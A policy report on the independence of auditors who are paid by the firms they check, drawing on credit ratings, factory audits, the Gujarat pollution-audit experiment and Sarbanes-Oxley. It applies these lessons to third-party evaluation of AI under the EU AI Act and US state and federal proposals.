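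Even in a field with settled methods, regulators can overlook an assumption about how people will react. The FAA had rules, test pilots and decades of experience, yet the safety case for MCAS still relied on pilots reacting within four seconds. The hospital is making the same kind of assumption if it expects its clinicians to notice the four bad summaries in every hundred. It could test this by including some summaries with known errors in a trial, away from real patients, and counting how many the clinicians catch.

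## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

Poly Implant Prothèse chose and paid the firm that certified its breast implants. Auditors in accounting, food safety and many other fields work on similar terms. This is risky because a client that chooses its auditor can reward a lenient one. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites clear precedents for companies compromising their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

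This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose all auditors are sincere, but some are strict and others lenient. If strict auditors lose 30% of their clients each year and lenient ones lose 10%, then after five years the strict auditors will have 17% of their original clients and the lenient ones 59%. The company selling the record summariser could produce the same effect on a small scale by trying two testing firms and rehiring the one that graded its summaries more leniently.

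### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

The usual reply is that auditors depend on their reputation. A certificate is worthless if everyone knows the issuer will sell one to anybody, so a sensible auditor would rather lose a client than sign a false report.

That depends on how much the auditor has to lose. Suppose a false report has a 5% chance of coming to light, and the auditor would lose all its clients if it did. An auditor with 50 equally valuable clients that lies to keep one of them would lose 2.5 clients on average, which is more than it gains. With only three clients, the average loss is 0.15 clients, so the auditor is better off lying. This is a worry for AI because there are only a few frontier developers to work for.

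Reputation can also give an auditor a reason to be lenient. The people who rely on a report want an accurate auditor, but if the client chooses the auditor, one known to be lenient may win more business.

Even a huge auditing firm can fail to be independent of a client. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million the year before, about half of it for consulting and other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored problems rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. The scandal destroyed the firm. Enron had supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Those few people got most of the reward for keeping the client, even though a ruined reputation would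 hurt everyone at Andersen.

### What happened when rating agencies changed who pays

Credit rating agencies provide a better test than a single scandal. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and investors originally paid for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds.

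When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save the issuer $51,000 a year in interest. Jiang and colleagues used Moody's ratings as a benchmark, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were riskier or had higher expected fees, which gave it more reason to please the issuer.

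These results don't show which ratings were right, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* makes the case that letting issuers pay should give the agency more confidential information, because the issuer and the agency then have a contract. If so, some of the higher ratings could have been more accurate.

Later evidence counts against that explanation. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but defaulted just as often. If the agency had privately learned something reassuring about them, they should have defaulted less. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

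Going back to having investors pay for credit ratings may not solve the problem. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, with three that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they also gain when a high-interest bond gets a good rating.

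Reputation probably restrains the agencies somewhat, since S&P's ratings would otherwise have risen by more than a fifth of a category. But losing it seems to do them little harm. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, yet three of them still do at least 95% of the business of rating corporate bonds, according to Penn State.

### Who pays for factory audits

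Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories couldn't distort the results.

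Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and factories seldom chose the auditor. So this difference may come mostly from who paid, and a factory that also picked its auditor might get an even more lenient report.

Money was not the only influence on what auditors reported. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations if someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Teams with more training reported more, and so did teams that included women.

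Short and colleagues had no independent count of the violations at each factory, so they could tell that some auditors reported fewer than others, but not how many violations all of them missed. They mention a factory in Pakistan where a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified its working conditions a few weeks earlier.

### The Gujarat experiment

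In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers compared auditors' reports with independent measurements. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator.

Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could bar those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

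Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this type of audit. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

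- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

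Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The table shows the results for dust and soot from boiler chimneys.

| Share of plants | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system, within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system, just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just within it | 39% | 14% |

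Auditors under the old system were apparently inventing readings just low enough to pass. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%, though the last row of the table suggests some auditors were still inventing numbers. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better firms.

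The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged measurements at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

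Plants had a reason to respond because the regulator acted on what it knew. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Honest audits might have changed nothing if the regulator had ignored them.

### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts of the new system mattered, because every plant under that system got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to measure the effects reliably.

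The parts also depend on one another. If a plant can choose its auditor, it can look for a lenient one even when a pool pays the fee. An auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, even an honest auditor can't afford to make them.

The accuracy bonus probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. But they had also reported more pollution in the first year, before there was a bonus. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently checked their work, but this wasn't true at plants under the new system. They may have realised that checks were now possible at old-system plants too. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment because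 the researchers didn't randomise them.

The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pool would work as well if the polluting plants paid into it. The plants might then try to influence whoever ran it.

Gujarat changed its rules in January 2015, and 3ie, which helped to fund the study, says the new scheme cited it. The state now requires the random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and a second check on their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is a research network that Duflo co-founded.)

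### What changed after Enron

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor will check. The law also banned auditors from selling certain other services to audit clients, required audit partners to rotate, and created a board to oversee auditors.

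An auditor can no longer sell certain services to a company it audits, such as bookkeeping or designing financial software, because it might end up checking its own work or risk losing a lucrative contract by being strict. The evidence for this ban is weak. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined fees from before the ban and found that companies that bought software design or internal audit work from their auditors were not clearly more likely to have to correct their accounts later, though companies that bought miscellaneous other services were.

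Under rotation rules, the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, though the firm can stay. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that errors in companies' accounts were no less common after a change of partner, but that companies uncovered more old ones. This fits the finding that returning factory auditors report less. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for the stronger measure of replacing the whole firm, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that even replacing the firm isn't enough if each new one has the same reason to please the client.

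**The oversight board.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms' work and can fine them. Public companies and brokers must fund it, so no audit firm can threaten its budget by refusing to pay. This reform has the best evidence. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms, and Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the repeat checks in Gujarat.

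Inspections work less well if the auditor knows what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

The law as a whole is hard to judge because it changed many things at once for every public company. It also left the basic incentive in place. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

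### Who else could pay for AI evaluations?

Several proposals would go further for AI and stop developers from choosing or directly paying their evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Where the money comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Fees from developers |
| Regulator-appointed reviewer | The regulator | The developer under review |
| Insurance | The insurer | Premiums from developers |
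| Public funding | A public body | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry |

**A pooled fund.** The most detailed plan is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which compares today's AI evaluations with credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Under the plan, the law would require developers to pay into a fund on a sliding scale. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay one for each job.

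Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the test. A committee would judge their competence before comparing prices, and could rotate the work among qualified bidders. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the results, and would keep a reserve for repeating tests. The evaluator couldn't sell advice on fixing the problems it found.

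The Gujarat study supports much of this design, but its researchers assigned auditors by lottery, whereas the plan's committee would compare bids and could favour evaluators it likes. Kalkar and colleagues would keep developers and evaluators off the fund's governing body and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget. But somebody still has to appoint the committee. A government that wanted its own AI companies to win could appoint people who avoid tough evaluators, and a committee of campaigners could favour tough ones. If the fund paid for most of the work, an evaluator that fell out of favour would have few other customers. Kalkar and colleagues say that political and ideological conflicts need more research. They also work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from a compulsory fund.

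The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would also assign auditors neutrally. Koivula and Tlaie prefer a voluntary fund, to which developers might give 0.05% of what they invest in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million for a leading company by their estimate. A voluntary fund could start sooner because it needs no new law, but a developer that disliked its evaluators could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a similar weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into the board's trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

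Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. If the regulator makes the appointment, the firm can't shop for a lenient reviewer, and no permanent fund is needed. But the regulator must know enough to see that a review is necessary and to recognise a good reviewer, which is difficult in AI, where governments are short of experts.

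A government can also keep its choices secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, criticised a White House plan for evaluating frontier models. According to a report it cited, the government would not reveal which companies the plan covered, what criteria applied or who the "trusted partners" were. Without this information, the public couldn't tell whether the reviewers were independent of the companies or of the government. Publishing the reviewers' names and the rules for choosing them would solve much of this problem without exposing any confidential tests.

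An insurer has a good reason to want an accurate evaluation, because it pays if a product that passed causes harm. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. TÜV Rheinland comes from the same tradition, but it certified the PIP breast implants for their manufacturer and didn't insure the patients.

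An AI insurer could charge less to developers that pass a strict evaluation. But one fault in a widely used model could harm people in many countries at once, and insurers have few past accidents to base prices on. An insurer also has too little reason to prevent accidents that do far more damage than its policy covers. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident does $20 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2.5% of the cost. Developers won't need much insurance unless the law makes them liable for the harm.

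FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded laboratory that could compete with industry for staff and stay free of commercial interests. It would take no fees from the companies it evaluated, but it would depend on politicians, who could cut it. The Pentagon's testing office, for example, lost about half its staff by order of the official it reports to. Sharing the cost with industry could make such cuts less damaging. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US government and the motor industry, and separate committees review its research without the sponsors' involvement.

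### Are there enough evaluators to assign?

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and all could do much the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised. An organisation that is good at testing whether a model can attack computer networks may know little about biology or children's education. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, so a fund set up now would have no agreed way to decide who was qualified.

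Conflicts of interest could further reduce the number of evaluators the fund can choose from. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some skilled evaluators may come from AI companies and still own shares in them, while others may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. If ten organisations can test for a given danger and half have staff with such ties to the developer, the fund has five to choose from. Excluding shareholders is fairly easy, but a ban on later jobs at developers would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

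Repeat checks are an easier first step because they need fewer people. Developers could keep hiring their own evaluators while a small public team repeated a random fifth of the tests, using an ordinary customer account where possible. This should at least catch invented or careless results. But Duflo and colleagues warn that checks alone give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if clients can still reward leniency by rehiring them. The team would also need to publish how often its tests confirmed each evaluator's results, and a regulator would have to stop using evaluators that did badly.

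## Which AI rules require an outside check?

Most AI rules still let companies check themselves. The European Union will require outside assessments of some biometric systems and of AI in products such as medical devices, which often needed one already. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and New York City has required them for some hiring software since 2023. California and Connecticut have set up ways to approve evaluators but don't require anyone to use an approved evaluator.

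### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One group covers sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The other covers AI that is itself a product regulated under older EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. All high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must show that the system meets these requirements before selling it.

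Under internal control, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which is self-attestation, though against requirements set by law.

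The other route adds a notified body, the kind of private firm that certified the PIP breast implants. It examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation. It can also see the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. That is far more access than most outside evaluators have today. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the provider can't sell the system.

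The table follows the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*, as amended in 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services |
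| Infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, benefits, policing, migration, courts | The provider |
| Regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A company can sell software that grades exams, ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan without any outsider checking it first. The European Commission's *Recital 125* explains that today's certifiers are experienced in product safety, and that AI systems outside that field pose different risks. The Act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

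This is a reasonable concern, since a firm that inspects lifts may not know how to tell whether a hiring tool discriminates. But certifiers won't learn to assess hiring tools if nobody hires them to do it. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to more uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge how well internal control has worked, somebody will have to examine a sample of the systems that providers approved themselves.

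### Later dates and a narrower duty

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, postponed them because the official standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

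| | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses, such as biometrics and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also exempts more systems, because the requirements generally don't cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that releases its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without ever doing the assessment. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply.

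Some product laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it follows official standards. The amendments also clarified that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't remove that option, provided the manufacturer also follows official standards that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI. An implant will still need a notified body, because the law on medical devices requires one.

Whether the hospital's record summariser needs an outside check depends largely on what the seller says it is for. If doctors are meant to use its output to choose a treatment, it will probably count as a medical device and need to be assessed by a notified body. If it is meant only to help staff find and condense their notes, it may not be high-risk. A seller that wants to avoid an outside check therefore has a reason to describe its product modestly, even if clinicians will rely on it heavily.

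A provider can normally choose its own notified body, so it can look for a lenient one. The amendments remove that choice for certain high-risk systems, mainly where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. The Commission's AI Office will be responsible for the outside assessment of these systems. The Commission will assign the work to a notified body, which will act on its behalf, and the provider will pay. This resembles the British practice of having a regulator appoint the reviewer at the company's expense. The change will affect few systems, because regulated products are mostly excluded and the other sensitive uses don't need an outside assessment.

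### The code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable ones count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must evaluate them and reduce that risk. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A developer that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in another way.

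Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. The one for comparable models lets a developer avoid repeating a costly evaluation for a small update, and the one for failed searches prevents a shortage of experts from stopping a release. But the developer makes the initial judgement in both cases, and it partly controls how hard evaluators are to find. If it offers two weeks' access at short notice, the best evaluators may be busy.

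The code is stronger on access. Evaluators should be able to see a model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to test the version with the fewest safety measures. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so outside tests of only the public version show how well the refusals work but not what would happen if someone got round them.

### Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors

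Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

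The Illinois duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The law defines independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also be competent, with experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. The developer must give the auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read these documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

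These rules prevent a developer from owning its auditor or paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still choose a lenient auditor and rehire it every year. The law doesn't require developers to change auditors, auditors to be assigned at random, or anyone else to repeat the checks. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer a large consulting contract. Gujarat's old rules for pollution audits required auditors to be certified and rotated, but auditors still invented readings.

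Nobody licenses the Illinois auditors. While the bill was before the state senate, Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to prohibit "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (WTTW, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Legislators then added detail on who could do the work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the detail is still sparse, with no licence, registry or board that could discipline a bad auditor. The competence requirement probably excludes someone like Curran's neighbour, but the developer initially decides whether a candidate meets it.

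The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test any models or judge whether the framework would prevent a disaster, so a company could get an excellent report by fully following a weak framework.

If the auditor finds material failures, its report must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, redacted where needed to protect such things as trade secrets and security. A bad report brings no automatic penalty and doesn't stop a release. But the state's attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The report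 would be useful evidence in such a case.

That evidence may be incomplete, because the attorney general receives the redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, though the developer must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The developer must also describe and justify its redactions, as far as it can without revealing what they protect, which should make a blatant attempt to hide a bad finding easier to challenge.

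### California and Connecticut approve evaluators but don't require them

California has done almost the reverse of Illinois. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it does not require developers to hire one. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, as Kalkar and colleagues explain.

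Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors will have to register by 2029.

SB 813 covers checks of systems and models against state law. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, also covered assessments against "an advanced safety standard". A system can comply with every relevant California law and still perform badly, so a seller that advertises a state-designated verifier should tell buyers what the verifier checked.

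A company that expects a bad result can choose not to request a check. Designation could still be useful, because a hospital or an insurer could require a designated IVO in its contracts. An Illinois developer that hired an IVO designated by California would also have better evidence of its auditor's competence than Illinois law requires.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a small voluntary pilot. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess companies' AI systems against state standards. A company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" if someone sues it, which is a real incentive to take part because a successful lawsuit can cost far more than an assessment. But if an IVO wrongly passes a system, people the system harms may find it harder to win compensation.

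The state picks the IVOs and writes the standards, so companies have less room to shop around than in Illinois. The pilot allows at most five IVOs, so it can't show whether enough qualified evaluators exist for a larger scheme. It could show how often IVOs disagree if the state had two of them assess the same system separately and compared the results.

Other states are less advanced. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for evaluators, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or their methods became obsolete.

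### What Congress is considering

Congress hasn't passed an audit requirement for frontier AI, but two bipartisan proposals would create one. The table compares them with the state schemes. It is based on the laws themselves and on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the legislation.

| | Who approves evaluators | Is an assessment compulsory? | What evaluators check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yearly, for large frontier developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
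| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Compliance with state law |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Risks of AI systems, against state standards |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Twice a year, for large frontier developers | Compliance, and whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Twice a year, for the largest frontier developers | Whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risks |

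The more detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It is a discussion draft, so it has no legal force. It would make the director of CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek's model, responsible for licensing IVOs.

An applicant would have to submit a plan of its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. CAISI would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, ignored its plan or fell behind the technology. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. An IVO would therefore lose its business for being too lenient, a harsher penalty than Illinois threatens. But the developer would still choose and pay the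 IVO, subject to CAISI's rules on conflicts of interest.

Unlike the Illinois auditor, an IVO would have to decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The draft treats them as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $1 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, so it fails. No existing test can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions.

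The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the more general point that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Licensing can exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators, but it can't supply evaluation methods that don't exist yet.

If the audit found problems, the IVO would recommend corrections. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer would have to tell CAISI what it had done or planned to do in response, and include the IVO's signed opinion on whether that was enough. If a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days.

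The draft would fine developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to hire an IVO or misrepresenting the results. It sets no fine for inadequate safeguards. CAISI's regulations would have to cover when corrective action is required, so the strength of the law would depend heavily on who wrote them.

The draft would also require the IVO to tell CAISI within seven days of realising that a new ability or a change to the model had undermined an earlier conclusion. An Illinois developer could release several models between annual audits.

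Under the federal draft, CAISI could see the whole report, so the government would learn more than under the Illinois system, where officials have no clear right to the full version. But the public would learn less, because the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the report and exempts it from freedom of information requests. A law could give the regulator the full report and the public a redacted copy.

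If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this limit is that a small evaluator couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and fear of lawsuits might keep good evaluators out of the market. But the limit would also protect careless evaluators. Under such a rule, the women who sued TÜV Rheinland over its certification of PIP implants would have had to show wilful misconduct rather than negligence.

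The audit requirement would begin within a year of the law's passage and expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, which allows about four rounds of audits. The draft would also override some state laws on AI development. If Congress left the Illinois law in place, developers might need only one audit, because Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law whose audit rules were at least equivalent to its own.

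Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, the Department of Commerce would license IVOs, and CAISI would develop frameworks and standards for their work. Common standards would make it easier to spot an unusually lenient IVO, since several IVOs would apply the same tests.

Anthropic had been circulating a different proposal in Congress, a confidential draft bill that Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or do $1 billion of damage.

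Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from an official who dislikes them or favours a rival. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet when a model's safeguards are weak and nobody has yet misused it. An evaluator could show that the safeguards fail in one attempt out of ten but still be unable to show that an attack is coming soon. Anthropic said it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

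### What happened in New York City

Most of these laws are too new to judge, but New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions, if the employer relies on it heavily enough. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool before using it.

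The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. For example, if a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

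The definition of independence is close to the one Illinois later adopted. An auditor isn't independent if it helped develop, sell or use the tool, or if it has a material financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer can choose the auditor.

Few employers seem to have posted audit results or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit results from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13.

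The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and others leave enough of the decision to a person that the law doesn't apply. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and needn't explain its decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or outside its scope. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide that the law never applied to it.

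The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, though it could have asked employers directly. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. Those who tried might not have reached the department, because the city's 311 helpline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

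The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. As in Gujarat, a second review of the same evidence produced a very different result, but here the regulator had done the first review.

Illinois has avoided one of these problems by basing its law's coverage on a company's revenue and computing power, rather than the company's own view of how much it relies on a tool. From 2027 large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audits posted online and see which companies' audits are missing. With perhaps a dozen companies to watch, Illinois officials can make the comparison themselves in an afternoon.

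Like New York's law, Illinois's sets no standard of safety or fairness that the AI itself must meet, so an audit can reveal a serious problem without obliging anyone to fix it.

### Certificates that companies choose to buy

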